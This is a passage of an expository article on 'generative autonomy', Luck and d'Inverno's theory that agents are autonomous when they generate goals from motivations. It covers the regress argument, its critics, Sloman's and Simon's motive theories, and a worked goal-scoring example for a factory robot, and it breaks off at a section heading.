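# Generative autonomy: agents that produce their own goals from motivations

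## Goals, motives and the two meanings of autonomy

Generative autonomy is the idea that an agent is autonomous if and only if it can produce its own goals. An agent here is anything that acts towards a goal, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. On this view, an agent needs motivations to produce goals. Motivations are standing sources of action, such as hunger or curiosity, that do not serve any further goal. The computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno developed the idea into a formal theory from 1995 onwards, during their research on software agents. This meaning of "autonomous" competes with a more familiar one, which describes a machine that works without human supervision.

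Two warehouse robots illustrate the difference. An operator orders the first to drive to the charging point. The second receives no order, but its designers gave it a standing disposition to keep its battery charged, which grows stronger as the battery runs down until it produces the goal of charging. An observer who saw only the two robots driving to the charging point could not tell them apart. On the generative view, only the second robot is autonomous, because its goal arose inside it rather than coming from somebody else. A sceptic will reply that the difference is smaller than it looks, because somebody designed the second robot's disposition.

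Roboticists have proposed machines of the second kind. In a 1991 list of principles for building an intelligent robot, the computer scientist David Waltz called for innate drives to guide the machine from moment to moment. The robot's "desires" would include a kind of laziness, which limits energy use, and a kind of hunger, which keeps the battery charged.

### Goals, subgoals and motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, define a goal as a describable state of affairs to be achieved in the environment, such as a full battery or a parcel on a doorstep. A motivation is any desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate or adopt goals, and that affects the outcome of its reasoning about them. Their example is greed, which is not a goal because it doesn't describe a state of the world to be achieved. Greed may give an agent the goal of robbing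 a bank, and the reason to pursue it, if the agent's other motivations permit. In most people, fear or decency would prevent this.

Goals can also come from other goals. Suppose an operator orders a third robot to take a parcel across town. The robot calculates that its battery will not last the journey, so it adds a stop at the charging point to its plan. The operator did not order it to charge, but charging is only a subgoal, a goal that the robot holds as a means to another. If the operator cancels the delivery, the robot no longer has that reason to charge. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

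The general terms for this contrast are "derivative" and "non-derivative", which Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) explain in terms of importance in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*. A goal has derivative importance when the agent recognises it as a means to an important end. Its importance depends on both the end and the alternatives. For example, a particular charging point may serve a vital delivery but matter very little because there are five others on the way. Something has non-derivative importance when it matters to the agent in itself. Beaudoin and Sloman's examples are a person's moral and aesthetic preferences, attitudes to other people and political ideals.

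Final goals and motivations are easy to confuse because both are non-derivative. A final goal is a state of affairs that the agent can reach and be done with, whereas a motivation outlasts the goals it produces. In the second robot, the disposition to maintain power weakens when the battery is full and strengthens again as it drains, each time producing a new goal of charging. That goal serves no other goal, but it does arise from the motivation.

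The third robot also came up with a goal that nobody gave it, and much of what looks like initiative in present AI systems is of this kind. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of AI agents. For example, a passenger names the destination or an engineer names the programming task, and the system chooses subgoals and plans. Chai and Railton add that animals and people also form and change their end goals. Being inventive about means does not by itself make a system autonomous in the generative sense.

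### Why AI research came to need motives

For decades, AI researchers hardly asked where goals come from, because programmers supplied them. A planner, for example, is a program that searches for a series of actions leading from the present situation to a desired one, and someone has to specify the desired situation before it can start. Nothing inside the program explains why it has that goal rather than another. Luck and d'Inverno complain that supplying goals this way cut reasoning off from an agent's circumstances in the world.

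One remedy is to have the agent adopt a goal whenever the conditions for pursuing it hold. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative* (2003), object that animals often respond differently to the same cues. A hungry dog empties the bowl that a well-fed dog walks past. Since the surroundings are the same, the difference must lie inside the animal, and they attribute it to motivation. But a belief can also make the difference, because a dog that has learned that the food in that bowl is bitter will walk past it too. Sloman's definition of a motivator, which Beaudoin and Sloman quote, allows for this, since it has motivators produce, modify or select actions "in the light of beliefs". The argument does establish that surroundings alone cannot determine what an agent will do, and that a theory which supplies only beliefs is incomplete.

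Herbert Simon had met the same difficulty much earlier, in psychology. His *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) responded to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had pointed out that human thinking almost always serves several motives at once and is never entirely separate from emotion, whereas programs that simulated thinking showed neither feature. Simon granted that most of these programs appeared to run on a single top-level goal, because they were built as hierarchies of routines. A program for walking to the 1400 block of a street calls one routine for walking the length of a block and another for crossing an intersection, and each of those calls smaller routines. Everything the program does serves the top-level instruction. In people, however, hunger, fear or a sudden movement can interrupt a task unrelated to it.

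Simon kept the hierarchy and added ways for new goals to enter it. A drive, such as the need for food, evokes a goal, which the organism acts on at once if it is idle and otherwise queues. The queue works only if meeting all the needs takes a small fraction of the organism's time and each drive evokes its goal early enough. Hunger, for example, must set in while the organism still has enough reserves to last through the search for food. For needs that cannot wait, Simon added an interrupt. A drive strengthens with the hours of deprivation, and at a certain threshold its goal becomes urgent and displaces the current program. With battery charge in place of food, this description nearly specifies the second robot.

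Simon used "motivation" for "that which controls attention at any given time". This defines motivation by its function and doesn't specify its origin, so an operator's order that took control of a robot's processing would qualify as well as hunger does. Simon also treats "goal" and "motive" as near synonyms. A theory that makes autonomy depend on where goals come from needs a more precise definition.

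### Sloman's springs of action

In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman (1978) sketched the parts an intelligent system would need. Alongside a store of beliefs, he included a "motivational store" for purposes, preferences, principles, fears and ideals. Some of these motives are derived from others, as means to ends. Many never lead to action, because they have low priority, no opportunity arises, or a principle overrides them. A separate index records which purposes each activity serves, so that when the system discovers it has already achieved a purpose, it can stop any activity that served only that purpose. Sloman wanted motives to be stored explicitly because a system whose motives were only implicit in its decision procedures would find it much harder to work out why it acts as it does, and to change how it acts.

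Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, argued that emotions involve interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. They held that the real or imagined fulfilment or violation of one motive can disturb processes that other motives have started. Explaining emotions therefore requires explaining motives first. As Luck and d'Inverno summarise it, a mind requires a "store of 'springs of action'", and these springs are its motives. A motive is any representation, whatever its form, that the agent uses in deciding what to do, such as a desire, wish, taste, preference or ideal.

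Sloman and Croucher divided motives into two orders. First-order motives directly specify goals, while second-order motives act on other motives. Second-order motives include motive generators, which produce new motives, and motive comparators, which resolve conflicts between motives. In a delivery robot, for example, a generator would produce a desire to recharge when the battery charge falls, and a comparator would determine whether that desire outranks the current delivery.

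They also distinguish motives from "mere subgoals", although a subgoal can come to be valued as an end if the agent loses the information about its reason. Someone who saves for a house, gives up on the house and keeps saving now values saving as an end. Sloman's index of purposes suggests that this could happen in a machine when the entry linking an activity to its purpose disappears but the activity continues. If so, a goal's content does not show whether it is derivative, and one has to know why the agent still holds it.

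By 1991 Beaudoin and Sloman had stated explicitly that people have several independent motivators, with no single top-level goal behind them. These motivators need not be measurable on a common scale. A person may judge one plan by its effect on health and another by its effect on friendships, with no fixed trade-off between the two, so the ranking of goals is often only partial. To study such a system, Beaudoin and Sloman proposed a simulated nursery in which a "nursemaid" program looks after robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches, fall ill, run out of battery or, when crowded, start hitting one another. Simple robot nannies report more of these problems than the nursemaid can deal with. Recharging a baby is one of many tasks that need its attention, and the research problem is how it should choose among them.

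Luck and d'Inverno drew from this work a two-level picture in which one kind of attitude gives rise to another. Their motivations, which form the upper level, resemble Sloman's motive generators more than his first-order motives, which already specify goals. They also call the upper level "in some sense innate", which matches Sloman's account less closely. Beaudoin and Sloman count political ideals among the things that can matter non-derivatively, and nobody is born with political ideals. An agent could acquire a motive late, from experience or from other people, and still hold it for its own sake, so a non-derivative motive need not be innate.

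### Unsupervised action and self-chosen ends

Meanwhile, the word "autonomy" had acquired two meanings. *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (Haselager, 2005) describes how roboticists came to use it for performing tasks independently, while philosophers used it for the capacity to choose one's own goals. Haselager thought this difference prevented a straightforward debate between the two groups about whether any robot is autonomous.

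The two meanings are easy to tell apart in ordinary life. A night watchman may work without supervision from dusk to dawn and still be pursuing someone else's goal, making every round because the employer's schedule requires it. An apprentice who freely chose the trade is pursuing their own goal, even if a master supervises them closely all day.

Engineers have good reason to care about the watchman's kind of autonomy. A driverless taxi's passenger chooses the destination, but the taxi has to avoid a collision in a fraction of a second, with no time to consult anyone. Chai and Railton accordingly define autonomy as the capacity to perceive, decide, plan and learn more or less without external control. But even within robotics, the word can refer to different things. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* contrasts one study in which more autonomy led people to trust a robot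 more with another in which it led them to trust the robot less. According to the paper, both results can be right because the studies were about different forms of autonomy.

Some researchers in the 1990s already thought autonomy required more than the absence of supervision. According to Luck and d'Inverno, Luc Steels distinguished automatic systems from autonomous ones, which must also form and adapt their behaviour while they operate. By that test, most robots of the time were only automatic, because their designers still controlled them. But an agent could pass the test by finding better and better ways to reach a goal that someone else had set. Luck and d'Inverno therefore also required motivations, which distinguish autonomous agents from all other agents in SMART, their formal framework.

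The 2003 chapter called the two senses "variable" and "generative" autonomy, the names in its title. Variable autonomy is the degree to which an agent can achieve its goals without intervention, and designers may raise or lower it. Generative autonomy is the ability to generate one's own goals. Luck and colleagues support this second sense with the Greek roots of the word, self and law, and read the laws an agent gives itself as its goals. An agent that needs help with a goal it generated is still autonomous in this sense. They also say that generative autonomy does not come in degrees, because an agent either can generate its own goals or cannot. They reach this absolute view by setting aside, in a parenthesis, the possibility that goal generation might itself have degrees.

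They accepted independence, the other sense of the word, as a practical approximation to autonomy that has the advantage of being measurable. An engineer can count how often a person had to step in. To find out whether a robot is autonomous in the generative sense, the engineer has to trace its goals back to their source, because a robot that has driven to its charging point ten thousand times without help may have been following a standing order.

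## The view that autonomy is the ability to generate goals

By the mid-1990s, researchers were using "agent" for everything from office software to robots, and many who worked on systems of cooperating programs used "agent" and "autonomous agent" interchangeably. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) separated the two terms, defining an agent as something that has goals and an autonomous agent as an agent that also has motivations. They wrote the definitions in Z, a software specification notation based on elementary set theory, so a thing can be classified by checking which of its sets, such as its goals or motivations, are empty.

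### From entities to autonomous agents

The definitions start from attributes and actions. An attribute is any perceivable feature of the world, such as a tree being green or standing in a park. An action is an event that can change the state of the environment. A goal is a set of attributes describing the state of affairs the agent is to bring about.

This view uses four nested classes. An entity is anything with at least one attribute. An object is an entity with at least one capability, meaning an action it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal, and an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation. An agent with no motivations is called a server agent.

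In *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development*, Luck and d'Inverno apply these conditions to a tea-cup and to a robot that fits tyres in a car factory.

| Class | What it must have | Tea-cup | Factory robot | What its next actions depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Attributes | Stable, hard | Red, large, heavy | (An entity need not act) |
| Object | Capabilities | Support, store | Lift, carry, hold | The environment |
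| Agent | Goals | Store tea | Fix tyres, charge | Goals, perceptions and the environment |
| Autonomous agent | Motivations | None | Achievement, hunger | Motivations, goals, perceptions and the environment |

The last column shows what each class adds to the explanation of behaviour. A mere object responds directly to its surroundings. An agent's goals also affect what it does and what it notices. For example, a robot fitting tyres may notice that a tyre is flat and ignore the car's colour. In an autonomous agent, motivations influence both attention and action. Two autonomous agents with the same goals, in the same place and with the same perceptions, can therefore act differently.

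Readers are most likely to resist the example of the cup. A cup that nobody is using is only an object. When someone fills it with coffee, it serves that person's goal of storing the coffee, and so becomes that person's agent. If the owner turns it upside down on a stack of papers, it becomes an agent for a different goal, holding the papers in place. Luck and d'Inverno don't think the cup literally possesses a goal, only that it satisfies one. They rely on a dictionary sense of "agent" that other researchers had left out, "one who acts for another". By the same reasoning, a rock is an agent while a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs.

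Such a broad definition gives them a way to describe relationships. Suppose a half-full cup of tea is on a café table. A waiter who believes it is storing a customer's tea will leave it, and one who believes the customer has finished will clear it away. The waiter needs to know whose goal the cup serves, and would need to know the same about a robot.

An object is an agent in this sense only temporarily, and observers can disagree about whether it is one. An autonomous agent does not go back to being a mere object, because its motivations keep supplying it with goals. In the formal framework, an agent keeps the same goals for as long as it exists, so new goals make a new agent out of the same object. An autonomous agent is therefore a continuing series of non-autonomous agents, each of which replaces the last as the goals change.

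The robot can belong to any of the classes. Without a power supply, it is an object that can do little more than prop things up or weigh them down. With power but no goal, it can only move at random and is still an object, unless somebody finds the movements entertaining, which makes it an agent. Once it has the goal of fitting tyres, it is an agent, even if the goal is only implicit in its wiring. Luck and d'Inverno make it autonomous by giving it motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of fitting tyres. When its power runs low, it may replace them with the goal of recharging, and when it has worked so long that it might overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing.

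The formal condition is less demanding than this example suggests, because it requires only that the set of motivations not be empty. The Z specification treats motivations as a basic type with no internal structure, so only the definition of "motivation" mentions the ability to generate goals. In 1995 Luck and d'Inverno acknowledged that they had not yet explained how motivations generate goals, and they supplied a mechanism in later work. Another problem is that a motivated robot does not count as an agent when it is idle and has no current goal, so they suggest giving it a "null goal" at those times.

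In the bank robbery example, greed provides the reason and the goal specifies what the robber must do. Neither can replace the other. Greed could lead someone to rob a bank or to ask for overtime, so it does not determine the goal. The same goal can also come from a different motivation, such as the fear of a cashier whose family is being held hostage.

### The regress of adopted goals

Luck and d'Inverno's main argument for including motivations starts from their definition of an agent. The cup has a goal only because a drinker has one. If every agent were like the cup, each would need another agent to supply its goals. The argument runs as follows:

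1. Every agent has at least one goal.
2. It either generated that goal itself or adopted it from another agent.
3. If it adopted the goal, the other agent had a goal already, because a goal has to exist before one agent can pass it to another.
4. That other agent, too, either generated its goal or adopted it.
5. A chain of adoptions cannot go back for ever.
6. So every chain starts with an agent that did not adopt its goal from anyone.
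7. That agent generated its goal from its motivations, and is therefore autonomous.

A delivery robot, for instance, gets its goal from a dispatcher, who is carrying out a manager's instruction, and the manager is responding to a customer who wants a parcel. The chain ends with the customer, because nobody told the customer to want the parcel. The third step relies on a remark in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) that a goal must first be created and only then, if necessary, transferred. The remark also rules out circular chains, since even if two agents pass a goal back and forth, one of them must have had it first.

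The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume made a similar argument about reasons in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure, but then he can give no reason for wanting pleasure. Hume concludes that one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another, so something must be "desirable on its own account".

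The two arguments have the same form, but Hume traces the reasons of one person, whereas Luck and d'Inverno trace goals from one agent to another. These chains can end in different places. Suppose a daughter takes over her father's project of restoring a boat, and after his death wants to finish it for its own sake. Her reasons end with the boat, yet she adopted the goal from him. No other agent gave the delivery robot its goal of stopping to charge, but it had that goal only as a means to the delivery. Luck and d'Inverno need a source that is neither adopted from another agent nor a means to something else. Hume's argument supports only the second requirement.

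Hume's version explains why people have ultimate ends, which the regress of goals does not. The man's reasons end with pleasure or the avoidance of pain, and Hume adds that these ends attract him because of human sentiment. Reason alone, according to Hume, cannot motivate action and can only show people how to get what they already want through appetite or inclination. This sentiment is much closer to a motivation than to a goal. Hume also thought that each creature's sentiments came from its constitution, and ultimately from the God who made it. A chain of reasons could therefore end inside a creature even though the chain of causes continued beyond it.

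The regress shows only that, if goals have to come from somewhere, some agent has a goal that it did not adopt. It does not show that any machine is such an agent, because all the chains that run through machines might begin with people. It also does not justify the last step, from an unadopted goal to a motivation. A fish might have evolved with the single aim of reaching a certain river. No other agent gave it that aim, and it does not pursue the aim for the sake of anything else, so the chain ends with a final goal that is built in.

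Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, argued that every goal-directed system has some built-in goals, and that a system without any could only react to the goals of an outside agent. In their view, a system is autonomous if it can choose which of its top-level goals to pursue, however it came to have them. A person who chooses between watching television at home and going to the cinema decides autonomously, even if both goals already existed. By this standard, a chess computer is not autonomous, because it has only one top-level goal. They doubted that any deterministic system could have a truly new goal, since every goal comes either from the environment or from the pursuit of a goal the system already has.

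Luck and d'Inverno could reply that a built-in goal belongs to whoever built it in. They say that ordinary programs serve their programmers' goals and have no motivations with which to generate their own, so the programmer is the autonomous agent. But this reply does not apply to the fish, which had no programmer. It is also risky, because programmers can build in motivations as easily as goals. If installing a goal only gives the agent someone else's goal, Luck and d'Inverno need to explain why the same is not true of installing a hunger for electricity.

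Covrigaru and Lindsay also raise a case that favours motivations. A program might generate goals at random from a fixed range. Other agents would not have supplied those goals, so the regress would stop at the program, but Covrigaru and Lindsay deny that this would make it autonomous. Most people would probably agree, since random goals reflect nothing about the agent. Luck and d'Inverno's definition correctly excludes the program, because a random generator is neither a desire nor a preference. Requiring a motivation therefore rules out a case that the regress argument cannot. However, requiring a built-in final goal would also rule it out, so the case does not decide between motivations and final goals.

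### Why the source should be a motivation

One of Luck and d'Inverno's other reasons for ending the chain with a motivation is that motivations, unlike goals, are not states of affairs. For example, a robber can describe the goal of an empty vault, but no state of the world would count as achieving greed.

In a footnote, however, Luck and d'Inverno concede that the distinction between goals and motivations depends on how one models the environment. If the model can represent "having more money than anyone else" as an attribute, then that can be a goal. They keep the distinction partly because putting so much into the attributes makes the model unnatural, and partly because dropping motivations would hide an important conceptual difference. They add that without motivations nothing would ground the chain of adopted goals, but a final goal can ground it too, as the fish example shows.

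Their own robot adds to the difficulty. They define its hunger in terms of maintaining power levels, and its achievement in terms of fixing tyres onto cars. Power levels and tyres on cars are both perceivable features of the world, so both motivations look like goals that the robot never finishes.

Covrigaru and Lindsay distinguish "achievable" goals from "homeostatic" ones, and hold that autonomous systems need homeostatic goals. A mother who asks her son to wash the dishes in the sink gives him an achievable goal, which ends when the dishes are clean. A butler who tells a new maid to make sure that there are always clean dishes in the cabinet gives her a homeostatic goal, which has no end and produces a new achievable goal of washing some each time the clean dishes run out. A homeostatic goal thus does much of what a motivation is supposed to do, since it persists and produces one goal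 after another, but it still describes a state of affairs.

They also admit that homeostatic goals do not fit easily with the standard definition of a goal, which they take from the AI researcher Allen Newell. On that definition, an agent with a goal is in one state and aims to reach one of a set of final states, and the goal ends when the agent reaches one. But the maid still has her homeostatic goal while the cabinet is full. Luck and d'Inverno could therefore argue that homeostatic goals are motivations, but they would then have to give up the claim that motivations never describe states of affairs, at least for hunger.

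The claim holds up better for greed. Someone who becomes richer than everyone else may be as greedy as before, so the footnote's goal captures only part of the motivation. Greed ranks states, with more money always above less, rather than picking out one as the target, and a ranking of states is not itself a state. Luck and d'Inverno allow for this reading when they say that a motivation might amount to a measure of utility, a number that expresses how good each outcome is for the agent. On this reading, motivations do differ from goals, as a ranking differs from a target, but a hunger that only keeps a battery above some level counts as a target.

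A second reason is that motivations vary in strength, which helps to explain why a robot that fits tyres in the morning stops to recharge in the afternoon. Its list of goals may be the same at both times, so something else has to determine which goal matters more at the moment.

But goals can have variable strengths too. An engineer could give the robot two standing goals, to fit tyres and to keep its battery charged, and make the second more urgent as the charge falls. The robot would switch to charging at the same point. A motivation's strength also does not have to vary, because Luck and d'Inverno let a designer fix it at a constant value. Variation in strength is a good reason to include changing priorities in a theory of agents, but it does not settle whether those priorities belong to motivations or to goals.

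Luck and d'Inverno's remaining reason for positing motivations is that agents in the same surroundings behave differently, as a hungry dog and a well-fed one do, although different beliefs can also cause this. The same reasoning applies to agents that already share a goal, and their differences in behaviour are harder to explain without motivations.

d'Inverno and Luck (2012), in *Creativity through Autonomy and Interaction*, give the example of crossing a river. Someone with time to spare will look for a bridge or a boat, which is more comfortable than swimming. Someone who is running from a wild animal may jump straight in. Both have the goal of reaching the other side, they argue, but different motivations lead them to pursue it differently. Here the motivation shapes each traveller's reasoning about the goal, as their definition of motivation requires. A goal could not do this alone,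 because "the other side of the river" says nothing about comfort or haste.

The example does not show different behaviour in the same surroundings, because one riverbank has a wild animal on it. The travellers could also be described as having different goals, one to cross dry and the other to cross before the animal arrives. The example works only if goals are fairly coarse descriptions, with the details left to motivations. That is a sensible way to build a model, but the example does not show that it is the only way.

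The historical example from d'Inverno and Luck comes closer to holding the goal fixed. James Watson, Francis Crick and Rosalind Franklin were all trying to discover the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick tried out models quickly, and by Crick's account their first was a fiasco. Franklin worked carefully from experimental data and avoided guessing. d'Inverno and Luck suggest that Watson and Crick were apparently motivated to reach the result by whatever means would work, and Franklin to obtain accurate knowledge, but they grant that nobody can know the scientists' actual motivations. The scientists may also have differed in how far they trusted model-building, which would be a difference in belief rather than motivation.

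These reasons make a good case that a theory of agents needs standing preferences as well as particular goals, but they do not show that an agent must have such preferences, in the strict sense, to be autonomous. Without them, a robot with several built-in homeostatic goals, each with its own changing urgency, would still end the chain of goal adoption, switch tasks as its condition changed, and sometimes respond differently to the same surroundings.

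If Luck and d'Inverno insist that a motivation is never a state of affairs, they must deny that this robot is autonomous, and none of their arguments justifies the denial. If they instead count its homeostatic goals as motivations, they can keep their theory, but "motivation" then means little more than any lasting source of goals that the agent did not adopt. This looser reading fits better with their decision to leave the nature of motivations open and with their description of the factory robot. It is also the one that the regress argument can support.

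### Autonomy without degrees

Covrigaru and Lindsay treated autonomy as a matter of degree that depends partly on the observer's judgment. They listed ten characteristics that make a system seem more autonomous, including robustness, selective attention and fluid movement. Luck and d'Inverno rejected this approach, arguing that autonomy "either exists or it does not" and stays the same in every context.

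This absolute view follows from the formal definition. A set of motivations is either empty or not, so an agent with one motivation is as autonomous as an agent with a hundred. The regress offers some independent support. Tracing a goal to its source means asking whether each agent in the chain got the goal from another agent. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the chain either continues or stops there. For example, when a robot delivers a customer's order, the customer is the source of the goal, and the robot is not a source of it to any degree.

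But autonomy could have a sharp threshold and still come in degrees above it. Two agents may both be able to generate goals, while one generates a far wider range of them from more motivations. Luck and d'Inverno's definition does not measure that difference, and they give no argument that it is irrelevant to autonomy. Critics who think autonomy comes in degrees, such as the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, could begin their objection here.

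The absolute view is more persuasive as an account of why needing help does not make an agent less autonomous. Luck and colleagues give an example from their own work, in which Michael wants to write a paper but cannot finish it alone. He needs a co-author, a laptop and a floppy disk to carry the draft home. If the co-author refuses, there may be no paper. This dependence affects whether he can achieve the goal, but the goal still originated with him. Covrigaru and Lindsay make a similar point about infants, whom people generally regard as autonomous even though they need constant help to stay alive.

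Luck and colleagues also allow an autonomous agent to put itself under somebody else's authority. People do this when they defer to a doctor or a lawyer, and an artificial agent might do it when it knows too little about a problem. Luck and colleagues describe such an agent as generating the goal of giving up its autonomy. That cannot be quite right on their own theory, because an agent that defers to serve its interests still has its motivations. It gives up its independence but remains autonomous in the generative sense.

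The same slip occurs near the end of the founding paper, where Luck and d'Inverno write that whether a software agent is autonomous depends on whether it can function independently of its users and modify its goals to suit the circumstances. Only the second condition concerns where goals come from, and Michael would lose some of his autonomy under the first every time he asked for help.

If motivations make an agent autonomous, it is also hard to see how anyone else could control it. Luck and colleagues accept that external control of autonomy is impossible by definition, although designers can choose motivations that will guide and constrain what the agent does. They consider this autonomy very dangerous in a system that controls tanks or missiles. The 2003 chapter calls for research into ways to give users more control, by coercing agents into certain decisions or perhaps through some machine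 equivalent of drugging or hypnosis.

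## How a motivation produces a goal, step by step

A robot with a draining battery may be motivated by hunger, but hunger is too general to act on, so some process has to turn it into a specific goal, such as having a full battery. Luck and d'Inverno sketched such a process in 1995. In 1998 they added a way to represent the strength of a motivation and a way for an agent to drop goals.

### From strength to action

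Luck and d'Inverno represent a motivation as a triple, (m, v, b). Here m is the kind of motivation, such as hunger, and v is its strength, a real number. The last item, b, is true if the strength is fixed and false if it can vary. At the start of a shift, the motivations of their factory robot might look like this:

- (achievement, 6, true)
- (hunger, 2, false)
- (self-preservation, 3, false)

The three motivations come from the paper, but the numbers are illustrative. Achievement, the robot's drive to fit tyres, stays at 6 all day. Hunger rises as the battery drains, and self-preservation rises as the machinery heats up. An agent's kind determines which motivations it has, while their strengths at any moment depend on the individual agent and its surroundings. Two robots of the same model therefore have the same three motivations, but hunger is stronger in the one that has worked all morning.

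Luck and d'Inverno suggest two ways for strength to lead to action. A motivation may have to exceed a threshold, as a drive does in Simon's account of interrupts, or the strongest motivation may take control. With a threshold of 5, both rules select achievement for the robot above. If hunger then rises to 8, the strongest-motivation rule selects hunger, but the threshold rule doesn't choose between hunger and achievement because both exceed the threshold. The advantage of the threshold rule is that it lets a robot do nothing when none of its motivations is strong, whereas under the other rule some motivation is always in control, however weak.

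Neither rule depends on what the motivation is called. In Luck and d'Inverno's example, a simple agent's curiosity is associated with the goal of avoiding obstacles, which most people would associate with safety. The triple allows this because m is only a label, and the designer decides which goals a motivation leads to.

### Scoring sets of goals

Once hunger is in control, the robot still needs a goal. In the 1998 account, it retrieves one from its goal base, a store of known goals that each describe a state of the world. Luck and d'Inverno specify this retrieval in three Z schemas, named blocks that declare variables and state the conditions those variables must meet.

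The schema *AssessGoals* defines two functions that score sets of goals by their effect on the agent's motivations. The agent has a non-empty goal base B and currently holds a set of goals G, where G ⊆ B. For any set S of goals from B, add(S) gives a whole number for the effect of achieving the goals in S as well as those in G, and drop(S) gives a number for the effect of giving up the goals in S. Both numbers depend on the agent's motivations and on G.

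*GenerateGoals* then selects a subset S of B with the highest score and adds it to the agent's goals G, giving G ∪ S. *DestroyGoals* selects the set S with the highest drop score and removes it from G, leaving G \ S. A goal that an autonomous agent generates lasts until the agent itself destroys it.

The agent scores sets of goals rather than single goals because goals can interfere with each other. Two goals that are each attractive alone may be useless together. Luck and d'Inverno say that an agent should not generate a goal it already has, or one that is incompatible with its existing goals. The empty set is also a subset of the goal base, so an agent can decide to add no goals.

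### The factory robot chooses

Suppose the robot's goal base contains three goals: a tyre attached, the battery charged and a pause taken. Luck and d'Inverno do not give a formula for the scores, so this example uses a simple one. A goal's score is the strength of the motivation it serves, and each incompatible pair of goals subtracts 10 points. The robot cannot fit tyres while it is charging or pausing, but it can pause while it charges. The robot starts with only a null goal, which the table leaves out because it serves no motivation and is compatible with everything.

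Achievement stays at 6 and self-preservation at 3, while hunger rises from 2 to 8 and then falls to 4. The scores are illustrative.

| Goals added | Hunger at 2 | Hunger at 8 | Hunger at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tyre | **6** | 6 | 6 |
| Charge | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Pause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tyre and charge | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Tyre and pause | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Charge and pause | 5 | **11** | **7** |
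| All three | −9 | −3 | −7 |

When hunger is at 2, the robot generates the goal of attaching a tyre, which serves its achievement motivation. When hunger is at 8, it generates the goals of charging and pausing. At 3, the two options would tie with 6 points each, and the schema would allow either.

In the last column, where hunger is 4, achievement is the robot's strongest motivation and the only one above a threshold of 5, so both of the simple rules would have it fit tyres. However, charging and pausing score higher, because the robot can satisfy two weaker motivations together. The schemas therefore describe a different way of deciding from the simple rules, one in which all the motivations can count at once.

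Luck and d'Inverno do not explain how the two accounts fit together. The strength v and marker b never appear in the schemas, and a scoring function that ignored the motivations would still satisfy the schemas. An engineer has to decide how strength affects the score, and much of the robot's behaviour depends on that decision.

### Giving up one goal for another

The table assumes that the robot is idle when it chooses. Suppose instead that it already has the goal of attaching a tyre when hunger reaches 8. Charging is incompatible with that goal, so adding it scores 8 − 10 = −2. Adding a pause scores −7, and adding both scores −9. The best option is to add nothing. Dropping the tyre goal would lose 6 points and gain nothing immediately, so the robot carries on fitting tyres, even though replacing that goal with charging and pausing would raise its total from 6 to 11.

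With these numbers, the robot will not add the goal of charging until hunger passes 10. It then holds two incompatible goals, and dropping the tyre goal gains 4 points, because this loses 6 points but removes the 10-point penalty for the conflict. An idle robot would start charging as soon as hunger passed 3. Some reluctance to switch is useful, since a robot that changed tasks at every small shift in its motivations would finish very little. But here the amount of reluctance depends on the penalty for incompatible goals, which is unrelated to how low the battery can safely get.

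Luck and d'Inverno intended the robot to make this exchange when its power runs low, and in 1998 they wrote that an agent should add the best goals unless it could do better by destroying some it has. However, none of the schemas compares adding goals with destroying them, or scores the two together. A designer could fix this by making the score for dropping a goal include whatever the agent could do instead. Dropping the tyre goal would then score 11 − 6 = 5, so the robot would drop it and go to charge. The theory does not include this fix, but permits it because the scoring function is left open.

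### What the schemas leave open

The origin of an agent's first goal is also unclear. *GenerateGoals* applies only to autonomous agents, and a new robot with three motivations but no goals does not count as one, so it cannot use the operation that would give it a goal. For the same reason, *DestroyGoals* can never remove an agent's last goal. The null goal avoids both restrictions, but someone has to supply it. This is awkward for a theory in which goals originate in motivations, though it is not a deep problem. Luck and d'Inverno could let an object with motivations but no goals generate goals, but they would have to give up their nesting of classes.

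A more practical difficulty is the number of sets to compare, which doubles with every goal in the store. Three goals have 8 subsets, ten have 1,024 and thirty have more than a billion. The schemas specify only which result is correct, so an engineer may look for a faster way to reach it. The problem is hard because goals can interfere with each other. If they never did, the robot could judge each one separately and take all those with positive scores. *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (Norman, 1997) describes finding the best combination of goals to attend to as NP-hard. No known method always solves such a problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of its size.

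The goal base never grows, because none of the schemas adds to it. If "coolant topped up" is not in the base, the robot cannot acquire that goal, however hot it gets. It can combine goals already in the base but cannot compose new ones, so "generation" may not be the right word.

The largest gap is in how motivations change. In the example, every change in the robot's choice followed from a rise or fall in hunger, but those rises and falls were simply assumed. In 1995 Luck and d'Inverno said that they had not specified how motivations respond to the environment. Three years later they described the process in general terms, drawing on research into animal behaviour. Eating is a "consummatory" behaviour, which reduces hunger directly, while walking towards food is an "appetitive" one, which makes eating possible. Luck and d'Inverno knew that real motivations are more complicated; for example,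 one event can affect several motivations, and a fall in some can cause others to rise. They set these complications aside because they wanted a simple model that would control behaviour adequately, and they left the details to whoever built the agent.

### Norman's alarms

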